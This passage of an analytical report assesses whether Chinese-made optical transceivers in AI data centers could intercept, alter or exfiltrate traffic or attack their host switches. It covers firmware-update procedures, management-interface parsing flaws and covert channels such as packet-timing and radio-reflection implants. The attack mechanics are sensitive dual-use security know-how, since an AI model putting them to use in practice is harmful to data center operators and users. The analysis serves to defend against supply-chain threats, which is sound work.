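# Security risks of foreign-made optical transceivers in AI data centers

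## What is an optical transceiver, and which of its parts run code?

An optical transceiver, or module, is a plug-in device that converts between electrical signals and light at one end of a fiber link. Chinese companies make most of the fast ones in AI data centers, and US officials fear that these companies could use them to steal data, install malware or disrupt service. Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has drafted a ban on imports of new Chinese models, though Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* reported that in November the FCC was still only considering one.

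Most parts of an optical transceiver do not run firmware, the software stored in a device to control its hardware. How much harm a hostile transceiver could do depends on its parts, especially which ones run firmware.

### One signal, from card to card

Suppose a GPU, the processor that does the arithmetic in AI training, has to send results to a GPU in another rack. It passes them to a network card, which runs at 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) in a current NVIDIA reference design (*Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*). The switch or network card that a module plugs into is called its host. Here the host is the network card, which splits the data into packets, adds symbols for error correction, and sends the result to the module over parallel electrical lanes.

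A current 1,600 Gb/s ("1.6T") module from NVIDIA has eight such lanes in each direction and serves two 800 Gb/s ports. Each lane carries 106.25 billion pulses a second. Each pulse has one of four voltage levels and so represents two bits, a scheme called PAM4. Older links used two levels. Using four leaves less room for noise and, according to Juniper's *Know Your 800G Transceiver*, requires more signal processing and error correction.

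The pulses smear into one another as they cross a few centimeters of circuit board and a connector. The first chip they reach in the module is the digital signal processor (DSP). It undoes the distortion, recovers the timing, determines which of the four levels each pulse represents, and sends out a clean copy. This process, called retiming, requires the DSP to determine the value of every bit, so all the traffic briefly exists in digital form inside this one chip.

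The rest of the outward path is analog. A driver amplifies the signal, which then varies the brightness of infrared light at about 1,310 nanometers, either by controlling the laser directly or through a separate modulator. In NVIDIA's module, each of the two connectors has four fibers that carry light out and four that bring it in, over distances of up to 500 meters. At the far end, a photodiode turns the light into a weak current, an amplifier converts that to a usable voltage, and the second module's DSP cleans up the signal again before passing it to its host, usually a switch. Credo, which makes these DSPs, shows the same sequence for its 800 Gb/s chip. A message that crosses several switches repeats this process at each hop.

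The module also has a microcontroller, a small, slow processor that keeps the module in working order but carries none of the traffic. In NVIDIA's module, it monitors supply voltage, temperature, laser current and the strength of outgoing and incoming light, and it raises an alarm when a reading crosses a threshold. It responds to the host over the management interface, a slow two-wire connection separate from the data path.

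Only the microcontroller and the DSP run firmware, although the microcontroller can adjust the settings of the driver, laser, photodiode and amplifier. The microcontroller is an ordinary computer with little processing power, and it will run whatever program someone loads into it. The DSP handles traffic in hard-wired circuits, because no general-purpose processor of that size could keep up with more than a trillion bits a second. Its firmware starts and tunes those circuits and selects among the functions the designer built in. Some of these functions are surprisingly powerful. Credo lists an on-chip crossbar, which can reroute lanes, and loopbacks, which send a signal back the way it came. Both have legitimate uses in design and factory testing.

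### Where errors get corrected

Forward error correction (FEC) sends extra symbols computed from the data so that the receiver can repair errors without asking for the data again. The usual Ethernet code at these speeds is RS(544,514). The sender appends 30 check words to every 514 ten-bit words of data, and the receiver can correct up to 15 wrong words in each resulting block. Each lane carries 106.25 billion pulses per second at two bits each, or 212.5 Gb/s, of which 200 Gb/s is payload and most of the rest is check words.

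Fast links depend on error correction. NVIDIA measures its module's receiver sensitivity at one wrong bit in a million before correction and none after it. Across eight lanes, that rate produces 1.7 million wrong bits every second. A healthy link should have fewer errors than this, but a low, steady rate is normal, and the hosts at both ends are designed to tolerate it.

On most links inside a data center, those hosts correct the errors and the module passes the check words along like any other bits, but some modules do more. The standards body OIF, which maintains the specification for managing modules, sorts them into three classes by how much they do with the data. "Basic" modules move signals between electrical lanes and fibers, whatever the data format. "Complex" modules process the data, for instance by doing FEC themselves. "Multiplex" modules wrap several incoming signals in new frames.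 A module's speed and price don't reliably indicate its class. Fluxlight, for example, sells a fairly ordinary 400 Gb/s data center module with an FEC block inside.

Whether a module does forward error correction (FEC) matters somewhat for security, because a module that does must find where each block begins, which brings it closer to being able to interpret the traffic. FEC doesn't protect against tampering, because the error-correcting code is public and uses no secret key. Anyone who can change the data in transit can also compute matching check words.

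### Kinds of module

The amount of programmable logic varies a good deal from one kind of module to another.

| Kind | Typical link | What handles the fast signal | Where FEC happens | What runs firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive copper cable | Within a rack | Nothing, only wire | Host | Nothing; a memory chip holds identity data |
| Simple optical module (100 Gb/s and below) | Within a building | Basic circuits, no DSP | Host | A microcontroller at most |
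| Retimed module | Between racks | DSP | Usually host | Microcontroller and DSP |
| Linear module | Between racks, short runs | Analog amplifiers | Host | Microcontroller |
| Coherent module | Between buildings or cities | Large DSP | Module | Microcontroller and DSP, sometimes with framing logic |
| Co-packaged optics | Switch to switch, switch to card | The switch chip | Switch | The switch and the controllers of its optical parts |

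Retimed modules are the main type used in AI clusters and the main subject of the dispute. Their weakness is that the DSP is expensive and uses a lot of power. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (2026) calls it the most expensive device in the assembly, and NVIDIA's fully retimed 1.6T module draws up to 27 watts. The module described in NVIDIA's *MMS4B10-XM TRO 1600Gbps OSFP Twin-Port 2xDR4* retimes only the outgoing signal and draws at most 19 watts, but it still has updatable firmware.

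Linear modules drop the DSP and leave its work to the switch chip. Cisco (2026) puts the power saving at 30 percent, and *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) gives a range of 25 to 50 percent. However, the module and host must be designed together, because the host has to compensate for whatever the module and the fiber do to the signal. Dropping the DSP also removes the only chip in the module that turns the traffic into bits, although linear modules weren't designed as a security measure. The remaining microcontroller could, at worst, misadjust or switch off the light.

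Coherent modules need far more computation than ordinary ones. Ordinary modules encode data only in the brightness of the light, while coherent modules also use its phase, which the receiver measures by comparing the incoming light with a reference laser. The Marvell module described in ServeTheHome's *Going 800Gbps at up to 1000km with the Marvell COLORZ 800* contains a DSP made on a 5-nanometer process, several generations newer than the process used for most ordinary network card chips. Coherent modules do their own error correction, and some combine several data streams into one. OIF's *CMIS* (2025) lists the standard versions for links of up to 120 kilometers and the extended versions for links of up to 1,000 kilometers. Coherent modules are much rarer than retimed ones, but they connect to fiber that runs outside the building.

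Co-packaged optics replace the plug-in module with optical parts mounted in the same package as the switch chip. NVIDIA uses this design in its Spectrum-6 switch, which it says has 512 lanes of 200 Gb/s each. *Nvidia reveals plan to scale AI 'factories' with co-packaged optics* (2025) describes an earlier NVIDIA design that combines 18 optical engines, made by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, with 36 laser inputs. Some firmware remains, since OIF counts both co-packaged optics and their detachable laser units among the devices that a host manages in the same way as modules. A buyer of such a switch mostly has to trust the switch maker and its suppliers, and no longer a separate module maker.

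### How many modules a cluster needs

Copper cable is usually enough within a rack. Beyond the rack, almost every switch port has a transceiver, every fast network card plugs into one, and every long link between sites has one at each end, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). Some of these modules carry the traffic that GPUs exchange during training, and others connect the cluster to storage and to users.

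NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that each GPU needs six transceivers, at about 30 watts and $1,000 apiece, so a million GPUs would need six million. Counting the links in the network gives the same number. A big cluster has three layers of switches. To carry every GPU's full traffic to the top layer, the network needs the equivalent of three links per GPU, one from the GPU's network card to the first layer, one from the first layer to the second, and one from the second to the third. Each link has a transceiver at both ends, which makes six per GPU.

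Six modules per GPU is closer to a ceiling today. NVIDIA's 1.6T module holds two 800 Gb/s ports in one housing, so a cluster needs only three modules per GPU if every link uses it at both ends. Smaller clusters can also use two layers of switches instead of three. With the 144-port switch that uses this module, two layers can connect 144 × 72 = 10,368 GPUs at full speed, and each GPU then needs four link ends, or two twin-port modules. The GPU network therefore needs roughly two to six modules per GPU, depending on size and design, and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would contain something like 300,000 to 600,000 modules. Storage links add to that total, and copper on the shortest links reduces it.

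The Foundation for American Innovation counts nearly 18,500 optical transceivers in a single cluster of NVIDIA's GB200 systems, which is plausible. Its claim that a typical AI data center has millions looks high. At three to six modules per GPU, even one million would imply roughly 170,000 to 330,000 GPUs, and few sites are that large. Cignal AI expected worldwide shipments of 42 million modules of 400 Gb/s and above for 2025 (*Optical component revenue reaches nearly 25b in 2025*, 2026).

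### Who makes them

Published market shares differ mainly because they count different things. Chinese manufacturers supply nearly two-thirds of the world's data center modules by units, according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026). Their share of revenue in 2025 was about 60 percent. The largest manufacturer, Zhongji Innolight of China, took about 27 percent of revenue, followed by Coherent of the United States with about 17 percent and then Eoptolink of China. Lumentum, also American, had about 6 percent.

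The market for the fastest modules is more concentrated. Innolight and Eoptolink together hold more than 60 percent of the market for modules of 800 Gb/s and above, according to figures from the research firm LightCounting cited in The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*. The article does not specify whether that share is of units or revenue, but it is the most relevant share for AI clusters because their operators buy these modules. A fourth measure is factory capacity. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese makers to have about 56 percent of the world's contract manufacturing capacity in 2026, and puts Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group together at about 46 percent, according to I-Connect007.

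A transceiver's brand doesn't always show who made it or where. NVIDIA has named the Chinese companies Innolight and Eoptolink, along with Coherent and Fabrinet, among the suppliers of the pluggable transceivers in its systems, so a transceiver sold under an American brand may have been assembled by a Chinese company. That company's factory may be in Thailand, where both Innolight and Eoptolink have built production lines.

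The Chinese module makers Innolight and Eoptolink buy their DSPs from Broadcom and Marvell, both American, and their lasers and optical chips from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric, according to Counterpoint Research. Caixin Global reports that Chinese firms lag far behind in advanced DSPs, so a typical Chinese module has an American chip in the data path. The module maker still has plenty of opportunity to tamper with it, because it chooses the microcontroller, assembles the parts and loads the firmware before shipping.

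### Three harms and one attacker

The officials' list includes theft and disruption, which are harms, and malware, which is a means of causing them. Considering three harms separately makes the risk easier to judge.

Interception means that a module copies data passing through it and the copy reaches the attacker. Getting the stolen data out of the network is called exfiltration. Sabotage means that modules make the cluster work badly or incorrectly, for example by adding errors, slowing links, altering data or wearing out early. Remote disabling means that the attacker shuts modules down at a chosen moment, presumably many at once and during a crisis. It requires an implant, which is hidden malicious hardware or firmware, and a trigger, which is the event that activates the implant, such as a date or a pattern in the data. Malware that spreads from a module into its host would give the attacker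 another way to do any of the three.

We assume the attacker is a state that can direct a supplier. It can have the supplier's engineers change a design or its firmware before the modules ship, it can use any keys with which the supplier signs firmware, and it may be able to choose which customer receives the altered batch. We also assume it has no agent inside the data center and no control of the switches there, since an attacker with those would have little need of the modules.

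## How does a switch control a module, and who can change its firmware?

A switch controls a module by reading and writing numbered locations in the module's memory, and it can load new firmware the same way. Updates therefore normally start at the switch, which the operator controls. An ordinary data center module has no network address, so its maker can't contact it over the internet. But the maker writes the firmware, and the switch has to process whatever data the module sends back, so a hostile module might be able to attack the switch's software.

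### The management interface

Modules of 400 Gb/s and above generally follow the Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS), which defines what the host and module send each other over the management interface. The details below come from CMIS revision 5.3 (OIF, 2024). OIF (2026) announced the release of version 5.4 after a May 2026 meeting.

The interface has two wires, one for a clock signal and one for data. The host starts every exchange, and the module can only respond. The module can signal an alarm on a separate wire, but it sends the details only when the host requests them.

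Addresses on this connection are eight bits long, so the host can reach only 256 bytes at a time. The lower 128 bytes always contain the same fields, including alarms and basic readings such as temperature. The upper 128 bytes show one page of a larger memory at a time, and the host selects the page by writing its number to a set location. One page gives the module's maker, part number and serial number. Others hold alarm thresholds, settings for each lane and test results.

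The identity page is only as reliable as whoever filled it in. CMIS allows the maker's name to be either the original manufacturer's or a reseller's, and the page's only built-in check is a one-byte checksum.

CMIS also lets vendors use at least 80 of the 256 page numbers, and half of the 65,536 command numbers, as they like. Ordinary management has to work without these extras, so an operator can ignore them. Legitimate uses presumably include calibration and factory testing, but an operator who has only the standard can't tell what a vendor's page contains or what writing to it does.

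The older scheme, SFF-8472, is much simpler. It covers the small SFP modules common at lower speeds. It gives the host two 256-byte blocks, one with identity data and one with live readings of temperature, voltage, laser current and light levels, and their alarm thresholds. It has no standard procedure for updating firmware, so a vendor that wanted to offer updates had to invent its own.

Other types of module had their own management specifications, and OIF (2025) presents CMIS as ending this fragmentation. A common procedure lets one piece of host software update modules from many makers. This makes updates practical across a large cluster, but anyone who takes over the software also gains access to all of those modules.

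### From power-on to light

When a technician plugs in a module, its microcontroller has two seconds to get the management interface working. The module then stays in a low-power state while the host reads its basic properties, including its maximum power draw. The host can check that figure against its own limits before letting the module power up fully.

The module also lists the signal formats it supports. The host selects one, assigns it to a group of lanes and supplies a valid electrical signal, which the module uses to tune its circuits. The transmitters stay off until the circuits are ready, and then turn on only if the host has not disabled them. The link can then carry traffic.

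The host can also turn a transmitter off, and the light must fall below 10 percent of its normal level within 100 milliseconds of the command. Other standard commands, which are optional, set up loopbacks, generate test patterns or swap lanes.

All of this assumes that the firmware works as specified. The microcontroller carries out the host's commands and reports the results, so hostile firmware could acknowledge a command and ignore it, or report normal readings when something is wrong. It could also use the test functions without a command from the host. The host's most reliable control is the power supply, which it can cut whatever the firmware does. But cutting the power doesn't remove an implant, because the module loads the same stored firmware when the power returns.

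### A firmware update, step by step

Firmware updates use a message system within CMIS. The host writes a command and its data to a memory page, and the module writes its reply there. Both the message system and updates are optional. If a module supports updates, its maker decides what they can change, which may include the microcontroller's program, stored settings and the DSP's firmware.

A module that supports the full procedure has two storage banks, A and B, that each hold a complete copy of the firmware, called an image. Suppose the module is running image A.

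1. The host reads the details it needs, such as the block sizes the module accepts and whether the module can restart without interrupting traffic.
2. The host sends the first part of the maker's file. Only the module can interpret this part, and it can use it to reject a file meant for another product.
3. The host sends the rest in blocks, which the module stores in bank B. The blocks hold up to 116 bytes or up to 2,048 bytes, depending on the method the module supports. A one-megabyte file would take about 8,600 of the smaller blocks or 490 of the larger ones.
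4. The host declares the download complete, and the module checks the new image. Image B can't run until it passes.
5. The host tells the module to run image B. This is a trial, and if the module resets during it, image A returns.
6. If the host finds that the new firmware works, it commits image B, which means that the module will start from B after every future reset. The host can commit only the image that is running, so it can't commit one that fails to start.

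The two banks protect against accidents. If the power fails halfway through a download, the old image is still intact. If the new image is faulty, the module returns to the old one at the next reset, unless the host has already committed the new one. The banks offer little protection against malicious firmware, which would pass the trial as long as it behaved normally.

Some modules have only one firmware bank, so they can't fall back on an earlier version. Others have a factory image as well as two banks, and the standard commands can't replace that image. An implant in it would survive ordinary updates, but would matter only if the module ran the factory image again or the implant could interfere with the firmware in the two banks.

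In step 5, the host can order an ordinary restart, which interrupts traffic, or one that tries to keep traffic flowing, since the DSP can keep working while the microcontroller restarts. CMIS requires only a best effort from the module, and the result depends on the maker's design. New DSP firmware is presumably harder to load without interrupting traffic. Some modules can also receive new firmware in the background while the host continues to monitor them.

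Updating firmware without interrupting the link is useful to an operator that doesn't want to pause a long training run. Because the link stays up during such an update, an unbroken link is not evidence that the firmware is unchanged.

### Passwords, checksums and signatures

CMIS passwords are 32 bits long and mainly protect features that vendors add. The standard prohibits requiring a password for any feature that CMIS itself defines, except a page set aside for the user's own data. CMIS defines a firmware update procedure, so a strictly compliant module shouldn't require a password for it. Some modules probably do anyway, since the Linux update command has an option for supplying one.

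If a vendor uses passwords, there are two kinds, and neither would keep out a hostile manufacturer. The operator can change the host password, but the standard publishes its factory default. The vendor sets the module password, and the operator can't change it.

Checksums guard against accidental damage. Each message carries a check code, and the module verifies a checksum for the whole image at the end of the download. But, as with FEC, anyone who alters the file can compute a new checksum to match. OIF also advises hosts not to assume that every module fully validates an image.

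A digital signature would be much stronger. The maker would sign each firmware image with a private key, and the module would refuse any image without a valid signature. The update procedure in CMIS 5.3 doesn't require this. It leaves the validation method to the maker, which can put a signature in its file and program the module to check it. A buyer therefore has to ask each maker whether its modules check signatures.

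Firmware signatures would help against an outsider, such as a criminal who has broken into the operator's management system and wants to plant firmware that survives a reinstall of the switch software. They wouldn't stop a state that can use the supplier's signing key.

Version 5.3 added one optional security feature, module authentication. During manufacture, the module receives a private key and a certificate that links the matching public key to the module's product and serial numbers. The host reads the certificate, sends the module a value to sign and checks the signature. A correct signature shows that the module holds the right key, which helps expose counterfeits and modules swapped during shipping.

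However, authentication doesn't show which firmware a module is running. That would require attestation, a cryptographic proof of the device's identity and its firmware. A genuine module with malicious firmware could pass the authentication test, as could any module from a hostile manufacturer. Older modules may not support the test, since any module that complied with version 5.2 also complies with 5.3.

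### Who can start an update

The host starts every exchange, so whoever controls its management software can start a firmware update. In a data center, this is normally the operator's network staff or automated software they have set up, since a large cluster has too many modules to update by hand.

Ordinary administrative software can update a module's firmware. NVIDIA provides a command-line tool that updates its modules through the switch or network card that holds them. SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches that Microsoft started, has separate commands to download, run and commit a firmware image, which correspond to the steps in CMIS. Linux has a built-in update command that requires administrator rights. It is stricter than CMIS because it blocks updates while the module's network port is active.

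The module's maker supplies the firmware file, either to the operator or to the switch maker. To add an implant after delivery, a hostile maker would have to get the operator to install it, most plausibly in an update that also fixed a real fault. Operators want such fixes and usually can't inspect the program inside the file. But they can refuse an update, delay it or try it on a few modules first, so the maker can't count on reaching a whole cluster on a chosen date. An implant already present at delivery avoids this problem.

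Some vendors have their own firmware update methods outside the standard procedure. If these use the management interface, the host still has to start the update. A person with a module in hand could also load firmware with separate programming equipment.

An ordinary module has no network address. Its identity page can include a three-byte number from the same registry that manufacturers use to build network addresses, but this number only identifies the vendor. The addresses in the traffic it carries belong to network cards, switches and computers. The module's microcontroller has no connection to the internet except through the host, and CMIS gives it no command for sending a message to another machine.

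This results from how data center modules are designed, and a module can be built differently. Some SFP modules for home fiber broadband contain a small Linux computer with its own network address, which other machines can reach through the data path. These modules run at a few gigabits per second at most and have a processor that handles network traffic. A fast data center module would need extra hardware, or unusual functions in its DSP, to be reachable in the same way.

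### Could a module attack its host?

A switch has a processor that runs its operating system, usually a version of Linux, and this processor normally has its own connection to the operator's management network. An attacker who used a hostile module to take over this processor could change where traffic goes, copy some of it to another port or reach other machines. This would give the module a route out of the data center, which it lacks on its own.

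The most direct way for a module to attack the host is through the data that the host reads over the management interface. The module can only return bytes when the host reads them. It can't write to the host's memory or send the host a command to run a program, so an attack would depend on a bug in the software that processes the returned bytes.

Several parts of CMIS could lead to mistakes in host software. The maker's name fills a 16-character field, padded with spaces and with no end marker, so software written to look for a marker could read past the field. A reply to a command includes its own length and can run to 2,048 bytes. If the host copies that many bytes into a smaller space in memory, it could overwrite other data. When a reply is longer than expected, OIF advises hosts to process only the expected length. Module authentication also requires the host to interpret certificates,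 and software that reads certificates has a long history of security flaws.

Text from a module may also leave the switch. Monitoring systems copy names and serial numbers into logs, databases and web pages, where badly written software could run the text as a command. These fields hold only sixteen characters each, which leaves little room for such an attack. The vendor's own memory pages can hold longer text, but it poses this risk only if the host's software reads those pages.

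In 2025, Linux developers fixed a flaw of this general kind in the code that checks a module's status during a firmware update. The code set aside one byte for the answer but read eight on a 64-bit machine, so seven extra bytes from the module's memory overwrote whatever was stored next to that byte. Their description of the fix includes a crash in which Linux detected the damage and halted the machine.

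This flaw would have been hard to exploit. The host had to be updating a module, an attacker could do little with seven bytes, and the protection that caused the crash would usually have stopped an attack too. But data from a module did corrupt the memory of the most privileged part of the operating system. A hostile maker would look for a similar mistake that is easier to exploit.

There appears to be no public report of a module taking over its host through the management interface, in an attack or a demonstration. That is only weak evidence that host software is safe, because this code has received much less public scrutiny than software that handles internet traffic. An attacker with the resources of a state could buy the same switches as its target and search their software for flaws in private.

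The attack would still be difficult across a cluster. Operators use different switch software and update it, so an exploit that the maker builds into a module may not work by the time the module is in service. Failed attempts could crash the management software on many switches and draw attention. SONiC reads modules with a program written mainly in Python, which prevents most errors like the one in Linux by checking memory bounds, although the drivers beneath it are written in C. On a server, the network card's own firmware often reads the module first, so an attacker might have to get through two layers of software.

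## Could a module copy, alter or send out the data passing through it?

An ordinary data center module probably can't spy on the traffic passing through it, because nothing in it can pick out packets or hold more than a few kilobytes of data. A module built for spying could copy small, well-chosen pieces of data, but it would have trouble sending them anywhere from inside a data hall. Altering data is easier in one respect, because the module doesn't have to send anything out of the building.

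Outside experts disagree about the risk. Schuman (2026), in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, quotes the consultant Aman Mahapatra, who calls a transceiver "comparatively dumb" and considers the near-term espionage risk from Chinese modules now shipping "thin". The analyst Irina Tsukerman takes the fear seriously because modules often contain firmware, memory and a management interface. Modules do often contain these parts, but the risk depends more on how much memory there is and what the firmware can access than on whether they are present.

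Interception takes four steps. The module has to see the data, select the part that matters, store it and send it out.

### Seeing the data

The DSP in a retimed module already works out the value of every bit passing through it. To read packets, it would also have to put the lanes back in order, correct errors, undo the scrambling, which evens out the signal but doesn't encrypt it, and find where each packet begins. Public standards describe all of these steps, and every network card performs them.

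The newest DSPs can already do some of the processing needed to copy or alter data. The chip in Credo's *Cardinal 800* (2026), made for 800 Gb/s and 1.6T modules, can decode the usual error-correcting code and regenerate it. Lanes of 200 Gb/s can also use a second, inner code, which adds 8 check bits to every 120 bits. A baseline proposal to the IEEE P802.3dj Task Force (2023) combines the two codes, and in a presentation hosted by the ITU, the module encodes and decodes the inner code.

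Such a chip can't interpret packets, mainly because it was designed without a packet reader and firmware can't add one. A firmware-only implant, the easiest kind to plant, therefore probably can't read the traffic.

This conclusion is only probable because product briefs don't list every function of a chip. For example, a debugging feature that saved a short stretch of raw signal would give hostile firmware a very small sample of the data. Credo puts the chip's delay at under 40 nanoseconds. An 800 Gb/s link delivers about 4,000 bytes in that time, which is roughly what the DSP holds at any moment.

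To spy on the data passing through it, a module would need different hardware, either an altered DSP or a second chip beside it. An altered DSP would have to perform as well as American chips, which Chinese firms still struggle to match. A second chip would need its own copy of each high-speed signal, and splitting off a copy weakens the original. A state could attempt either, but both would take much more work than a firmware change and would leave physical evidence.

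### Selecting what matters

Most of the traffic in an AI cluster consists of long runs of numbers. During training, GPUs exchange gradients (the corrections each GPU computes for the model) and activations (intermediate results that one part of the model passes to the next). If the cluster splits the model among its GPUs, they may also exchange weights, which are the numbers that make up the model and the most obvious thing to steal.

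Other links carry more readable material. Storage links carry training data, program files and checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Links toward users carry prompts and answers. Administrators' connections carry passwords and keys, though their software normally encrypts them.

The numbers passing through a module between GPUs would have no labels. The packets give memory addresses, but the cluster's software determines which part of the model is stored at each address, and engineers change that software often. One link may also carry only a slice of the weights. Weights change at every training step, so pieces copied on different days would come from different versions of the model.

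A finished model on a storage link is a better target. Model files commonly list the names and sizes of the arrays they contain, and the same bytes cross the network whenever a server loads the model. An implant could copy a different part each time, although a large cluster spreads these loads across many links.

The module would also have to pick out a tiny share of the data to send. A hidden channel of 1 Mb/s, which would be fast for a hidden channel, can carry only one part in 800,000 of the traffic on an 800 Gb/s link. A simple selection rule, such as copying packets with a certain port number, takes little circuitry. But the attacker doesn't know which link the module will end up on, and has to choose the rule before the module ships or find a way to change it afterward.

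Within these limits, a module could send out small secrets far more easily than model weights. A password or an encryption key takes up a few dozen bytes. At 1 Mb/s, a module could send 10.8 gigabytes a day, or nearly two billion words of plain text.

### Storing it

An 800 Gb/s link carries 100 gigabytes a second in each direction. At that rate, 512 megabytes of memory fills in about 5 milliseconds. A one-terabyte set of model weights crosses the link in 10 seconds, and a module would need a terabyte of memory to record all of it.

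Write speed would limit an implant's ability to store traffic more than capacity would. A terabyte of flash memory fits on a card the size of a fingernail, but the card can write only roughly 100 megabytes a second, a thousandth of the link's rate. Faster memory exists, but it needs many more connections, more space and more power. The implant would have to select a small fraction of the data to store and discard the rest.

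An implant that immediately sends out the data it selects needs very little memory. Storage matters more if the outgoing channel is slow or the attacker plans to recover the module itself. A supplier may get failed modules back under warranty, and a module with a few hundred gigabytes of hidden flash could carry out more data than most covert channels. The attacker would have to wait months and couldn't be sure which modules would return. An operator can prevent this by destroying failed modules instead of returning them.

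### Modules that already process traffic

For more than 15 years, companies have put packet processing into modules for legitimate reasons, though at much lower speeds than AI data centers use. The test equipment company JDSU sold monitoring software that used small probes inside optical transceivers to collect traffic data for central analysis, according to Lightwave's *JDSU offers PacketPortal cloud-based monitoring and troubleshooting*. The work began at Agilent in 2004, and fitting the probe into a single chip took about six years, according to ntop's *SFProbe*. The finished probes ran at Gigabit Ethernet speed, as Critical Comms' *PacketPortal JMEP micro Ethernet probe* notes.

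The Russian company Plumspace openly sold a module, called a "smart SFP", that contains a complete Linux computer. The blogger benjojo bought three for about $150 each and described them in *Ghost in the ethernet optic* (2022). The module has a single-core ARM processor, 512 megabytes of memory and about 4 gigabytes of flash, comparable to an early Raspberry Pi hobby computer. A programmable chip in the module can copy packets to the processor if they match either of two chosen port numbers. A more expensive software package can wrap matching packets and send them to a remote address.

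That module performs all four steps of interception, but its optical link runs at 1 Gb/s, and the Linux computer can exchange only 125 Mb/s with the network. An 800 Gb/s link is 800 times as fast as the module's optical link and 6,400 times as fast as the computer's connection to the network. The module is also noticeably longer than a standard one, and its case reached 55 to 60°C.

Cisco sells modules of this general kind for monitoring telecom networks (Cisco, 2025). They have their own network addresses, can generate test traffic and accept firmware updates over the network. Cisco offers remote packet capture only on the 1 Gb/s models. Its 10 Gb/s models draw 2.6 to 3.0 watts, and the modules take longer to start than the industry specification allows. One setting makes the module report a working link to the host even with no fiber attached, so the reported status doesn't prove that the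 link works.

The clearest measurements come from a research prototype in *FlexSFP* (Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the HotNets networking workshop which proposed that modules do simple packet processing for the switch. The researchers programmed a module containing an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, to replace the source addresses of outgoing packets. It did this at the full speed of a 10 Gb/s link, using a table with room for 32,768 traffic flows.

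When the researchers measured a network adapter's power draw, an ordinary module added about 0.9 watts and their programmable one about 1.5 watts, so the processing used roughly 0.6 watts. Scaling up from 10 Gb/s to 800 Gb/s multiplies that by 80, to about 50 watts. Marvell's *Spica Gen2 PAM4 DSP for 800G Optical Module Applications* (2022) advertises complete 800 Gb/s modules that draw less than 12 watts. The scaled-up FPGA design would draw far too much power to be hidden in a module of that kind.

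This estimate overstates the power a determined attacker's implant would need. The prototype's FPGA uses an old 28-nanometer process, while Credo's and Marvell's newest module DSPs use a 3-nanometer one. A chip designed for one fixed task also uses far less power than an FPGA doing the same job. An implant that checked only a few header fields might need a watt or two, which would be hard to notice in a 1.6T module that draws 20 watts or more.

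Tulumello and colleagues exclude searching deep inside packets from their design's scope. Pigasus, an existing intrusion detection design they list, would need about twice the logic and five times the memory of their chip. They also identify size, power and heat as the constraints on reaching even 100 Gb/s, though they expect newer chips and larger modules to help. Getting from 10 to 800 Gb/s therefore depends partly on money and chip design, but no published module comes close to 800 Gb/s.

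### Sending it out

An implant that had captured valuable data could send it in its own packets, hide it in other traffic for a cooperating device to collect, transmit it by radio, or encode it by varying the light.

#### Packets of its own

An implant could create packets that appear to come from the server at its end of the link. Legitimate chips already contain some of the necessary circuitry. For example, the 1.6T DSP described by Marvell (2024) can generate Ethernet packets for testing. But a test generator would normally replace live traffic, whereas an implant would have to fit its packets into gaps in the traffic or hold other packets back.

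The switch then has to forward the injected packets. The network that joins GPUs usually has no route to the internet, so a packet addressed to an outside machine would not reach it. An attacker would have a better chance on links that serve users or reach outside storage, but traffic there normally passes through firewalls, and a GPU server that contacts an unfamiliar address may set off an alarm. An operator could also detect injected packets by comparing packet counts, because the receiver's count would be higher than the sender's.

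#### A cooperating device

If a cloud company rents out the cluster, the attacker might rent a server in it and have the implant address packets to that server instead of to one on the internet. The company's separation between customers should block those packets, so this would work only if the company had made a mistake in setting up its network.

An implant could also send out data without creating packets by changing the timing of existing ones, which a device farther along the route could measure. Lee, Wang and Weatherspoon (2014), in *PHY Covert Channels*, did this on 10 Gb/s Ethernet by slightly lengthening or shortening the gaps between packets to represent ones and zeros. The hidden message crossed nine routing hops and thousands of miles at 81 kilobits per second, and software on the computers at either end could not detect it.

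The channel carries one hidden bit per packet, so its speed depends on the traffic that hides it. *PHY Covert Channels* (Weatherspoon, Lee and Wang, 2016) reports that shifting the gaps between packets by about 1.6 microseconds produced a bit error rate of 8.9 percent on the long route, while shifting them by only 0.2 microseconds produced 37 percent. At the lower error rate, even ideal error correction would leave about 46 kilobits per second of useful data.

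The sender in that study was a computer that controlled its own stream of evenly spaced packets. A module would have to delay someone else's traffic, which is irregular and may leave few gaps. Holding back an 800 Gb/s stream for 1.6 microseconds takes about 160 kilobytes of memory, about 40 times the amount of data that passes through Credo's DSP in 40 nanoseconds. The altered packets must also reach a place where the attacker can observe them, and packets between GPUs rarely leave the building.

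| Way out | Rate | Time for one terabyte | Data per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 800 Gb/s link itself, for comparison | 800 Gb/s | 10 seconds | 8,640 terabytes |
| Network connection of the Linux module | 125 Mb/s | 18 hours | 1.35 terabytes |
| Hypothetical hidden channel | 1 Mb/s | 93 days | 10.8 gigabytes |
| Packet timing, before error correction | 81 kb/s | 3.1 years | 0.9 gigabytes |

Many modules working together could send more. A thousand of them at 1 Mb/s each could move a terabyte in a little over two hours. But each would need to send a different part of the model, and the modules have no easy way to coordinate. Their combined 1 Gb/s would also be much harder to hide.

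#### Radio

*Reflecthernet* (Granier, Davy et al., 2026) demonstrates an implant in a copper network cable that lets an attacker recover Ethernet traffic by radio. The implant consists of two diodes and two resistors. It has no power supply and transmits nothing. The attacker aims a radio beam at the cable, and the data passing through changes how strongly the cable reflects the beam. The attacker then reconstructs the data from the reflections.

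The method worked across 3 meters of an ordinary office with about 20 milliwatts of transmitted power. The link ran at 100 Mb/s, and the implant exposed only one direction of traffic. Up to a tenth of the raw bits were wrong in the office test. During their work, the researchers used error correction to recover readable packets, including their addresses and contents. Their equipment could record for only about 2 milliseconds at a time, during which such a link carries at most 25 kilobytes. They regard the short recording time as a limit of their setup and suggest streaming the recordings to larger storage.

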